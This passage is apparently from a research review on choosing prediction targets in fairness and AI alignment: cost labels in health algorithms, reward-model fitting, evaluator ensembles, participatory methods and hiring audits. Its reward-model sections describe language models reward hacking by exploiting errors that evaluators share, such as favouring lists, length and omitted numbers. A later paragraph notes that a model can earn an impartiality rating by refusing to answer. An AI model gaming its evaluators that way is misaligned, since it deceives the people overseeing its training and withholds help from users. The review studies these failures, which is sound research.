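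Obermeyer and colleagues' data bear on this defence because they show which patients actually enrolled. Of those patients, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had instead drawn patients at random at each level of risk, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Having doctors in the process therefore did little to correct the algorithm's bias at this hospital, though the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgment, because enrollment also depended on eligibility rules and other administrative factors.

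It is unclear whether the new label reached patients. The paper describes an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to develop the repair further, with the "goal" of including it in a future version of the software. The same month, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. In its reply, as Government Technology reported, the company stressed that the researchers had found the cost model "highly predictive of cost", which nobody had disputed. At the Senate hearing in February 2024, Obermeyer testified that it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. None of these accounts confirms that any hospital received a corrected version. The 84% reduction is strong evidence that changing a label can work technically, but it does not show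 how many people the change helped.

### How practitioners choose labels

A developer might choose cost because the data are already available. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had turned vague concepts such as "healthcare need" into something a model could predict. Textbooks on measurement recommend defining the concept, designing a measure and only then collecting data. The interviewees mostly started with the data their organization already had and tried one candidate label after another. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

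The data scientists tried to satisfy five criteria: validity (whether the label captures the concept), simplicity, predictability, portability between settings, and the resources required. If a label failed on one criterion, they sometimes swapped it for another, combined several outcomes into one label, or gave up on the project. Cost does well on every criterion except validity. Insurers record it for every patient in the same units, it takes no extra work to collect, and models predict it well. Its poor validity is hard to see in the population as a whole because sicker patients do cost more on average. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost is an example of swapping labels, while the manufacturer's index combines several outcomes. The fifteen interviews can show how practitioners reason about labels, but they can't be used to estimate how often practitioners choose a bad one.

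AI models now take on some of this work. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Each task contained a trap. In child welfare, for example, an agency that screens reports of neglect needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing. But its records include children who stayed safe because the agency helped. A model trained on all the records will rate similar children as low-risk, and the agency may withhold help from the families who would benefit most.

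Under certain assumptions, the solution is to train only on people who received no intervention:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

X is what the records show about a person, Y is the recorded outcome, Y(0) is the outcome the person would have had without the intervention, and T = 0 means the person did not receive the intervention. The equation holds if, among people with the same X, the decision to intervene was unrelated to Y(0). The data must also include untreated people at every value of X for which the model will make predictions.

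Without hints, the six models that Zhang and Coston tested in August 2026 never applied a suitable method in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models did so in 23% of their answers on child welfare and 2% on healthcare, though they reached 78% on employment. When the instructions specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%. In 57% of their unprompted answers on child welfare, the newer models acknowledged the problem in the text but did not solve it in the code. Analysts may not notice, since in an experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Zhang and Coston's own tasks concerned the effect of past decisions, so the results do not show whether the models would have recognized that cost was a poor proxy for health. They suggest, however, that an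 organization should not let a model choose its label unsupervised.

### Testing for a forbidden proxy

An organization could also test whether a model has learned something it should not have. St. George's Medical School in London once used an algorithm trained on its past admissions decisions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities. It would have looked accurate when checked against more of those decisions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a different check, based on an idea from psychology. A questionnaire for depression has discriminant validity if it does not simply measure anxiety, which often accompanies depression. Likewise, a model meant to predict success at medical school should predict success better than it predicts race.

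The analyst names one or more permissible proxies, Y₁ to Y_M, such as grades and later employment, and one impermissible proxy, Ỹ, such as race. The analyst then recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome, since a score meant as the probability of good grades cannot be read directly as the probability of belonging to a particular race. L is the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The model has discriminant validity with respect to Ỹ if

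E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every j from 1 to M

To pass the test, the model must be worse at predicting the impermissible proxy than at predicting any of the permissible ones. The test assumes that the model fails unless statistical evidence shows otherwise, so a model cannot pass merely because there is too little data to detect a problem. A failure, however, may mean that the model predicts race too well or that the sample was too small.

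In Coston's admissions example, the model passed the test of discriminant validity for gender, but the test could not establish discriminant validity for race. When a model fails, Coston advises reconsidering what it predicts, and perhaps whether to predict anything at all. The usual response, by contrast, is to keep the label and force the model's error rates to match across groups.

The test would probably not have caught the health algorithm's problem if the analyst had named race as the impermissible proxy, because the algorithm predicted cost well and nothing in its training rewarded it for predicting race. The test might well have caught the problem if the analyst had named high cost as impermissible and chronic illness as permissible, but anyone who thought to do that would already have suspected the problem. The method is most useful when people know in advance what a model might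 wrongly learn.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model gets its label from people's choices between answers. Suppose that someone shown two answers to the prompt x chose y⁺ and rejected y⁻, and the reward model gives them the scores r(x, y⁺) and r(x, y⁻). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for this comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

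loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))]

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points. Training changes the model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. Each comparison pushes the model to widen the chosen answer's lead, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to that choice. A comparison that the model gets wrong by two points therefore pushes about seven times as hard as one it gets right by two points.

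The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every answer to one question would not change the loss. This is harmless when a single reward model chooses among answers to the same question. It becomes a problem when a developer takes the median or lowest score from several reward models, because each model's scores may be shifted by a different constant. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

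The data also provide little information about how to score answers unlike those that people compared. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. All 25 were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seeds used in pretraining, when a model learns from general text, and fine-tuning, when it learns to score answers. They were almost equally accurate on new comparisons of the same kind. For an assistant's replies, the largest models had an average accuracy of 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining usually gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 new ones. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to which answers a reward model will score highly once a language model's answers are optimized for high scores.

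### Better data and explicit requirements

More comparisons help, but Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the achievable gain grows very slowly as comparisons are added. More comparisons also don't correct raters' consistent mistakes. If raters overrate confident answers, a reward model trained on a larger dataset learns that bias more precisely. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of the field, likewise notes that a strengthened reward model can still inherit systematic biases. A larger dataset also doesn't settle whose judgments to collect.

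Developers can also break a vague goal down into explicit requirements, as a teacher does with a marking rubric. *Alignment via Generalization* develops a mathematical version of this idea. Each requirement has its own measure of failure, its own set of test situations and its own threshold τ for acceptable performance. The system should minimize the probability that it violates a randomly chosen requirement:

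P(average loss on the requirement > τ)

Once the system meets a requirement, exceeding it earns nothing more. The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Under a single average score, slightly more accurate imitation on wide, empty roads could outweigh a dangerous response to a rare hazard, but separate thresholds prevent this.

Thresholds also remove some of the incentive to exploit a proxy. If an answer only has to reach a minimum length, padding it further brings no benefit. The system may still meet the written requirements while violating unwritten ones, so the paper recommends leaving some requirements out of training and using them to test the system.

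Good evidence takes many requirements. The paper's measure of misalignment is the squared amount by which the system exceeds the thresholds, averaged over requirements, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. Its simplest method estimates how much worse this is on the whole population of requirements than on the training requirements. To estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the method needs

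N = 8 × log(4 / 0.05) / 0.1² ≈ 3,506

fresh requirements, each with ten test examples, along with the same number of examples from the training requirements. Halving the margin of error takes about eight times as many examples with this method, and about four times as many with a more elaborate one in the paper. Either way, the guarantee covers only the population of requirements from which the developer samples. If the same team writes both the training and test requirements, it may leave the same things out of both.

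### Why several evaluators can make the same mistake

Averaging the scores of several reward models should protect against answers that exploit a quirk of one model, because the others may give those answers low scores. This approach is attractive since it does not require collecting more data.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five reward models on two summarization tasks and one question-answering task. On one of the summarization tasks, a language model wrote many summaries of each text and the reward models picked the best. A larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with ordinary output from the same language model. It rated the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when five models with the same pretraining had, and 90% when five with different pretraining had. Groups with different pretraining also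 resisted overoptimization best in reinforcement learning. These results may be too favorable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones and could share their mistakes. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those data showed more reward hacking, although groups still did better than single models.

The five reward models still had several errors in common. In the original comparisons, about 8% of the assistant's answers were lists, both among those people chose and among those they rejected. After training against the models' average score, about 50% were lists. On one summarization task, summaries became twice as long and copied much longer stretches of the original text. On the other, where the reward models scored factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes easier to avoid. In each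 case, all the reward models gave the changed outputs higher scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. On answers like those in their training data, the models' scores differed when the models were uncertain. On less familiar answers, the models could all be confident and wrong. Some developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the models' scores differ, but this doesn't catch errors that all the models share.

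Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose there are J evaluators, the error in each one's scores has variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is then

Var(average error) = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls in proportion to the number of evaluators. If ρ is 1, averaging achieves nothing. In between, the panel is worth

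J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of additional evaluators will bring the total to two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5. That estimate may be somewhat too low. The researchers measured errors against another AI judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like a mistake that all the panel members share.

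The same mathematics explains why disagreement is a poor warning sign. Each evaluator's error can be divided into a part c that all evaluators share and a part u that is particular to the evaluator. If these parts are independent,

Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error appears in the first equation but not in the second, so how closely a panel agrees doesn't show how accurate its average is. No analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. If five evaluators each give an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all five may have overrated it by 3. Finding out which is true requires outside evidence of the answer's quality.

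Optimization then seeks out the shared error. When a system picks the best of K answers, Afrin and Shihab show that its expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the truly best of those answers, is at most

2 × √(2v log K)

where v limits the spread of the panel's average error and is close to its variance when errors follow a normal distribution. More searching raises this limit slowly. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 increases it by about 40%. But the result assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, which rules out the sort of undeserved top scores that make strong selection dangerous.

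Their experiment with real reward models found a modest benefit from combining them. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems reserved for testing. Panels of five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The panels' scores also overstated the quality of the selected answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a simple average at finding correct answers. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems on a single try, so the result may not carry over to more capable models.

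### Fairness constraints on reward models

If a reward model serves some groups less well than others, a developer can borrow directly from algorithmic fairness. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train a reward model on human comparisons while limiting the differences between groups. In the simplest version, qᵢ is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people actually chose, among comparisons that belong to group i. Training minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry loss subject to

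|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ γ for every pair of groups i and j

where γ is the largest difference that the developer will accept. During training, the penalty for exceeding the limit increases until the model complies. Other versions compare the groups separately for right and wrong predictions, or only among people who are alike in some characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

Choi and colleagues tried the method on three small language models, using questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. On questions that did not give enough information to answer, the bias score of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under the simplest constraint. Its accuracy on questions that did give enough information hardly changed. The other two models improved less. These comparisons are with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without a constraint,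 so some of the improvement may come from the additional training.

The paper also offers a proof that a language model trained against the constrained reward model will be at least as fair, within a small margin, as one trained against an ordinary reward model. The experiments do not test this, because they only use the reward models to choose among multiple-choice options or to rerank answers a language model has already written. Full reinforcement learning would give the language model much more opportunity to find answers on which the constraint no longer holds.

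A deeper limitation is that the constraint equalizes agreement with people's recorded choices. If those choices favour stereotypes for every group, a reward model can reproduce them equally well for each group and satisfy the constraint. The health algorithm had a similar problem, because its label was flawed even though its predictions matched that label about equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that fixing the problem required only a different label, not a new statistical technique.

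### Whether the repairs transfer

A repaired label can last because a predictive model ranks people who already exist. The health algorithm could reorder patients, but it could not create a patient with an unusual combination of diagnoses that would score highly. A patient's kidneys also did not change in response to the ranking. Once a developer has removed an error from the label, the repair should hold until medical practice or record-keeping changes. Hospitals might start recording more diagnoses if that got their patients extra help, so someone would need to check the label occasionally, but a good one could remain useful for years.

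A language model in training produces the answers that the reward model scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, as reinforcement learning continued, their reward models agreed less about the language model's latest answers, especially when the language model was only weakly constrained to stay close to its starting point. A developer who removes the reward model's preference for lists and resumes training may find that the language model now exploits another weakness. Afrin and Shihab exclude this situation from their guarantees, which can fail when the language model keeps changing in response to the evaluators. Developers therefore have to keep repairing the reward model with fresh comparisons of the language model's current answers. A repair could last, however, if the reward model only picks the best of a few answers from a fixed language model, because it is then in nearly the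 same position as the health algorithm.

The lesson about shared errors also applies to algorithmic fairness. If a hospital averages total cost, avoidable cost and the number of diagnoses to improve a label, the errors in these measures will be correlated, because all three depend on how easily patients can see a doctor. Adding a fourth measure based on insurance claims would help little for the same reason. A blood test has different errors, but hospitals have results only for patients who were tested. Examining a random sample of patients, including some who rarely seek care, would provide the outside evidence that is needed if Afrin and Shihab are right, but it would cost far more than using existing records.

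Coston's test is harder to apply to reward models. A developer could check whether a reward model predicts which of two answers is longer at least as well as it predicts which one people chose. This would catch a reward model that already relied heavily on length. But in Eisenstein and colleagues' data, the chosen summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and lists were about equally common among chosen and rejected answers. A test on those comparisons could easily have missed the strong preference for length and lists, because it appeared only once training had begun to exploit it.

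## Letting affected people define the target

Better labels and reward models measure a target more accurately, but someone still has to choose the target. A hospital that wants to prevent expensive crises needs a different label from one that wants to reach its sickest patients, and data cannot show which aim is right. Participatory methods give part of that choice to the people the system affects. Their influence depends on whom the organizers invite, what they let participants decide, how they collect and combine their views, and who can overrule the result.

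### A food charity's matching algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. A dispatcher chooses a recipient for each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose a convenient recipient, so 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh a recipient's need against the length of the drive. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year asking the people involved how to make that tradeoff (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

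The charity emailed its contacts, and 23 people joined: three of its own staff, eight employees of recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. All but one were white. Nobody took part as someone who eats the food, because the charity had no contact details for the people who do, and Lee and colleagues thought those people knew too little about the deliveries to judge the trade-offs. Employees of the recipient organizations spoke for them instead.

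The charity had already decided to use an algorithm. The participants chose how much weight it should give to eight factors, including travel time, the neighbourhood poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organization last received food. The researchers had drawn these factors from earlier interviews, keeping those that people mentioned most and that had reliable data.

Each participant built a model to vote on their behalf. They began by looking at 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and choosing which should get a donation. From these choices the researchers estimated that person's weights, β, in a simple score:

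score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is one factor, such as travel time. The estimation method is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Participants could then write a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor directly. On 50 new pairs, the trained models matched an average of 83% of a participant's choices and the handwritten rules matched 78%. The 15 participants who completed every session compared their two models and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the trained model and five the handwritten rule.

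The two methods sometimes produced different targets for the same person. One staff member favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote a rule, but when she compared specific recipients, she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons. An employee of a recipient organization chose the rule he had written, even though the trained model predicted his answers much better, because he thought policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case choices. *WeBuildAI* therefore warns that the way researchers ask can influence what people say they want.

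For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are m options, each model gives m − k points to the option it ranks in position k, and the option with the most points wins. Almost all the participants thought some groups should count for more. Averaging their suggestions gave the charity's staff 46% of the vote, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since only three staff members took part, each had about five times the voting power of someone from a recipient organization. The staff also kept the final say, since the software shows a dispatcher the top twelve options and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher picks one.

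The researchers simulated the algorithm's choices on 1,760 past donations. Dispatchers had sent about 5% of donations to the half of the recipient organizations that received the least food, and the algorithm would have sent them about 20%. The median poverty rate in the neighbourhoods receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation does not isolate the effect of participation, because the researchers did not build a second algorithm with their own weights for comparison. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the donations even more evenly, so part of the improvement may come from no longer relying on dispatchers' habits. But random choice would not have favoured poorer neighbourhoods, so the participants' weights probably helped direct food to them.

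The process also corrected staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some volunteers' models gave as much weight to need as to distance. One staff member realized that she had mostly been hearing from the people who complained.

### When families dispute the outcome

The participants in Pittsburgh could change the weights on a goal they largely shared, but child welfare agencies use models whose basic goal is in dispute. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county respond to reports of child neglect by estimating how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. Foster placement is a proxy for harm to the child, and it partly reflects the authorities' decisions. An audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats design choices in the tool as policy decisions.

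For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had dealt with child welfare agencies and people who worked in the system. They asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. Of the 32 who answered a survey question on whether current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 said no, five said yes and eight were neutral.

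Many participants thought the models measured the wrong thing. One worker who had grown up in foster care said that six past cases against a family meant the agency had failed to help six times. On that reading, a model that treats past cases as evidence of risk counts the agency's failures against the family. Participants suggested using the same data to evaluate agencies and caseworkers, or to find families who needed money or child care. Some worried that even an offer of help would bring more surveillance. Others wanted models to account for a family's strengths. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that research has consistently found that these tools focus narrowly on families' deficits.

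Some of the people who use the predictions have similar doubts. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that workers screening calls saw a mismatch between what the tool predicts and what they were trying to decide. The workers do not have to follow the tool. The county's human services department reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors regularly override its default decisions, which families cannot do.

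The workshops do not show what most families think, because the researchers recruited partly through an organization for parents affected by the system and spoke to few people who had been in foster care as children. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses. Both findings could be right, since people can welcome a tool that finds help for families and oppose one that decides whom to investigate. The choice of questions also affects the findings. Stapleton and colleagues point out that an earlier study, run in partnership with an agency, asked about specific design choices, and such questions leave little room to reject the project.

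### A public constitution for a language model

The best-known attempt to let the public define a language model's target is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), from the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. It built on a training method in which an AI judge compares answers using a constitution, a list of written principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic normally wrote the constitution itself, but in this experiment members of the public supplied the principles.

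The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as reporting crimes to the authorities. This left 275 statements.

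To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other, and calculated what Polis calls group-aware consensus:

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement. About 80% of all participants would then support it, but its consensus score would be only 0.48. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at about 0.72. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

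About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. Raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

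On questions from political opinion surveys, the public model's answers resembled those of Americans less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion, which fits the public's wish for impartiality. People may not want a chatbot to hold the same views they do, so a model that imitates public opinion is not necessarily doing what the public wants.

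The experiment shows that a developer can train a usable model on public principles, but it does not show how faithfully the model follows them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had investigated how far a model follows a particular principle in its constitution. The participants did not decide what should happen when principles conflict, so the model had to resolve them itself. They also had no say in the company's other decisions about AI.

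### Who rates the answers

People can agree on a principle and still disagree about which answers satisfy it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the same people about both. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online platform that pays study participants. Each participant described how an AI model should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. Participants then held up to six conversations each with AI models, some on topics where they expected people to disagree. At the start of each conversation, up to four of the study's 21 models answered, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

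The qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. The staff member in Pittsburgh showed a similar gap between her rule and her choices. A constitution and a reward model can therefore represent different targets even if both are based on input from the same public.

The models' ranking also depended on whom the researchers asked. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, while Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Participants chose their own topics, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in topic, although the researchers balanced the types of conversation to reduce this problem.

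Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Small panels were more likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. In the American data, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited people who were not men less well than the models representative panels chose. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population at least as well as representative panels' choices did, but suited people who were not white less well. A developer who looked only at the average rating would have preferred the white panel.

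No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

### How pooling hides a strong objection

Developers usually handle such disagreement by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting a single reward model. This is in effect a vote, though perhaps nobody chose the voting rule.

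Suppose that raters compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model is free to give each answer any score. Training under the Bradley–Terry model settles when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins:

Σⱼ P(i preferred to j) = Σⱼ 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The left side adds up the shares of raters who prefer answer i to each of the other answers. This sum is the average number of Borda points a rater gives answer i, since the Borda rule gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it. The right side is the reward model's prediction, and it is always larger for an answer with a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks the answers in the same order as a Borda count, but the order can differ if raters compare some pairs more often than others.

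A Borda count uses only the order of each person's preferences, so it ignores their strength. Imagine that 100 people compare three answers to a request for a wedding speech. Answer A contains a joke about stuttering, B is the same speech without the joke, and C is dull. If these people could rate the answers out of 10, they would give the following ratings:

| | A (joke) | B (no joke) | C (dull) |
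|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people who do not stutter | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 20 people who stutter | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Average rating | 6.4 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Borda points | 160 | 120 | 20 |

B has the highest average rating, because the joke raises the rating by one point for each of the 80 people and lowers it by seven for each of the 20. But A wins the Borda count. A reward model fitted to the comparisons would score A about 0.7 points above B, and a language model trained to maximize that score would learn to include the joke. The result would be the same if the 20 people had barely minded the joke and rated the answers 6, 7 and 6.5, because their ranking would not change. Hiring more raters from the same population would not help.

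Ratings, which PRISM collects, record how strongly people feel. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people, because one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate.

Group-aware consensus protects people differently, by letting objectors veto a statement if they form a voting group of their own, but not if they are few and spread across both groups. If 10% of each group objects and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls Anthropic's experiment a kind of majority rule, which is a fair description of how it treats small, dispersed minorities.

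Before pooling labels, developers need to know whether their raters disagree because some made mistakes or because they want different things. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide the error in a label into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the rater's consistent tendencies, and passing causes such as tiredness. A second version of their model allows the correct label to differ between raters, and they provide a test of which version fits a dataset better. Averaging is sensible if the raters share a target and make independent mistakes, but if their targets differ, the average is a compromise that looks like a measurement of a shared target.

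412 Food Rescue used the Borda rule too, but openly. Participants heard how it worked, discussed how many votes each group should have, and kept separate models, so a dispatcher could see when one group strongly disagreed with the others. In an ordinary pooled reward model, a person's influence depends on how many comparisons they made, and the trained model does not show where people disagreed. Developers could also keep separate models for different people or groups. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests combining the rankings of models from many contributors, as *WeBuildAI* did. However, the researchers assembled and ran their system centrally, and they say it does not put collective governance into practice.

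### Whether consultation legitimizes a settled decision

Critics of participation worry that an organization will consult people after making the important decisions and then use the consultation to defend those decisions. One participant in the child welfare workshops suspected that the inventors of predictive models were running the study to find out what objections to expect. Stapleton and colleagues were independent of the agencies, but they thought the suspicion was reasonable, because most earlier studies had helped develop such tools or been done with the agencies that use them.

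*WeBuildAI* gives the critics some support. Eight participants came to see the charity more favourably or to sympathize more with its difficulties before anyone had used the algorithm to deliver food. An organization could seek that goodwill for its own sake. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing in the results how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

Kirk and colleagues make a related complaint about their own project. They say that "participation remains thin" because the people whose feedback improves AI models do not usually share in the profits.

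Defenders of participation can reply that a developer who consults nobody still chooses a target, but with less information. They can also point to projects that the system's owner does not control. *Power to the People?* (2022) includes among its examples of participation Turkopticon, a tool that lets people who do small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk rate their employers. The paper adds that refusing to take part can be a form of participation. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organized against an algorithm meant to predict which children would enter the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

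Organizers can also commit themselves in advance. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for choosing which public projects to fund, in which a committee of citizens sets some of the allocation rule's parameters before the rule runs. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the rule spent their share of a virtual budget. Receipts make it harder for an organizer to ignore the votes, though the organizer can still offer a poor set of projects. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could not trace their influence so directly, because their statements passed through moderation, a cutoff, rewording and training.

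### Whether participation transfers

Participation works best when the organizers can identify the people affected and those people understand the decision. A local food charity comes close to meeting both conditions, though it left out the people who eat the food. The people affected by a chatbot are harder to identify, because its users live all over the world and its answers can also harm people who never use it. PRISM included people from far more countries than Anthropic's experiment did, but only those who could take part in English.

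Alignment has an advantage over the charity's problem because a language model can answer different people differently, whereas a donation can go to only one recipient, so the charity's participants had to settle on a single answer. Developers could personalize models to satisfy many of the people who disliked the most popular model in PRISM. Personalization would not resolve conflicts in which one user's preference harms somebody else, such as when a user who likes jokes about stuttering posts them where people who stutter will read them.

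Agreeing on a target also doesn't make its proxy harder to exploit. The charity's algorithm is partly protected because it only ranks organizations that already exist. Lee and colleagues argue that participants could gain little by misstating their preferences, since each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions. They had not tested this in practice, and their argument does not cover false information about a recipient, such as an inflated number of clients.

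A language model has many more ways to exploit the proxy. Even if the public agrees that answers should be impartial, training rewards whatever the AI judge rates as impartial, and a model can easily earn that rating by refusing to answer. Huang and colleagues interpret the public model's political refusals as a sign that it was following its constitution. They may be right, but without a measure of how well a model follows its principles, nobody can tell whether it has learned to be impartial or only to avoid the question.

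## Audits of decision systems and of AI models

Someone has to examine a model to find out whether it has learned to be impartial or only to avoid the question. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, by its owner or by outsiders. Auditors may have only a table of past decisions, or they may also have the software, its training data and the company's internal records. They apply a test, such as comparing how often a hiring tool advances men and women, and report the result to the owner, a regulator or the public. New York City has required such audits for some hiring software since July 2023, and researchers have studied the results closely.

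### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Every year an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main statistic is the impact ratio:

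impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the impact ratio with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, so this tool just passes. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

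Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, even though employers set their own cutoffs. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that women score 0.2 standard deviations lower on average. The ratio then depends heavily on the cutoff:

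| Who advances | Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| Top 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| Top 3% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 0.63 |

The published audit figure would be 0.85 even if the employer interviewed only the top 3%. A modest gap between group averages becomes a large gap in the tail, as in the care program with 300 places.

### What the published audits contain

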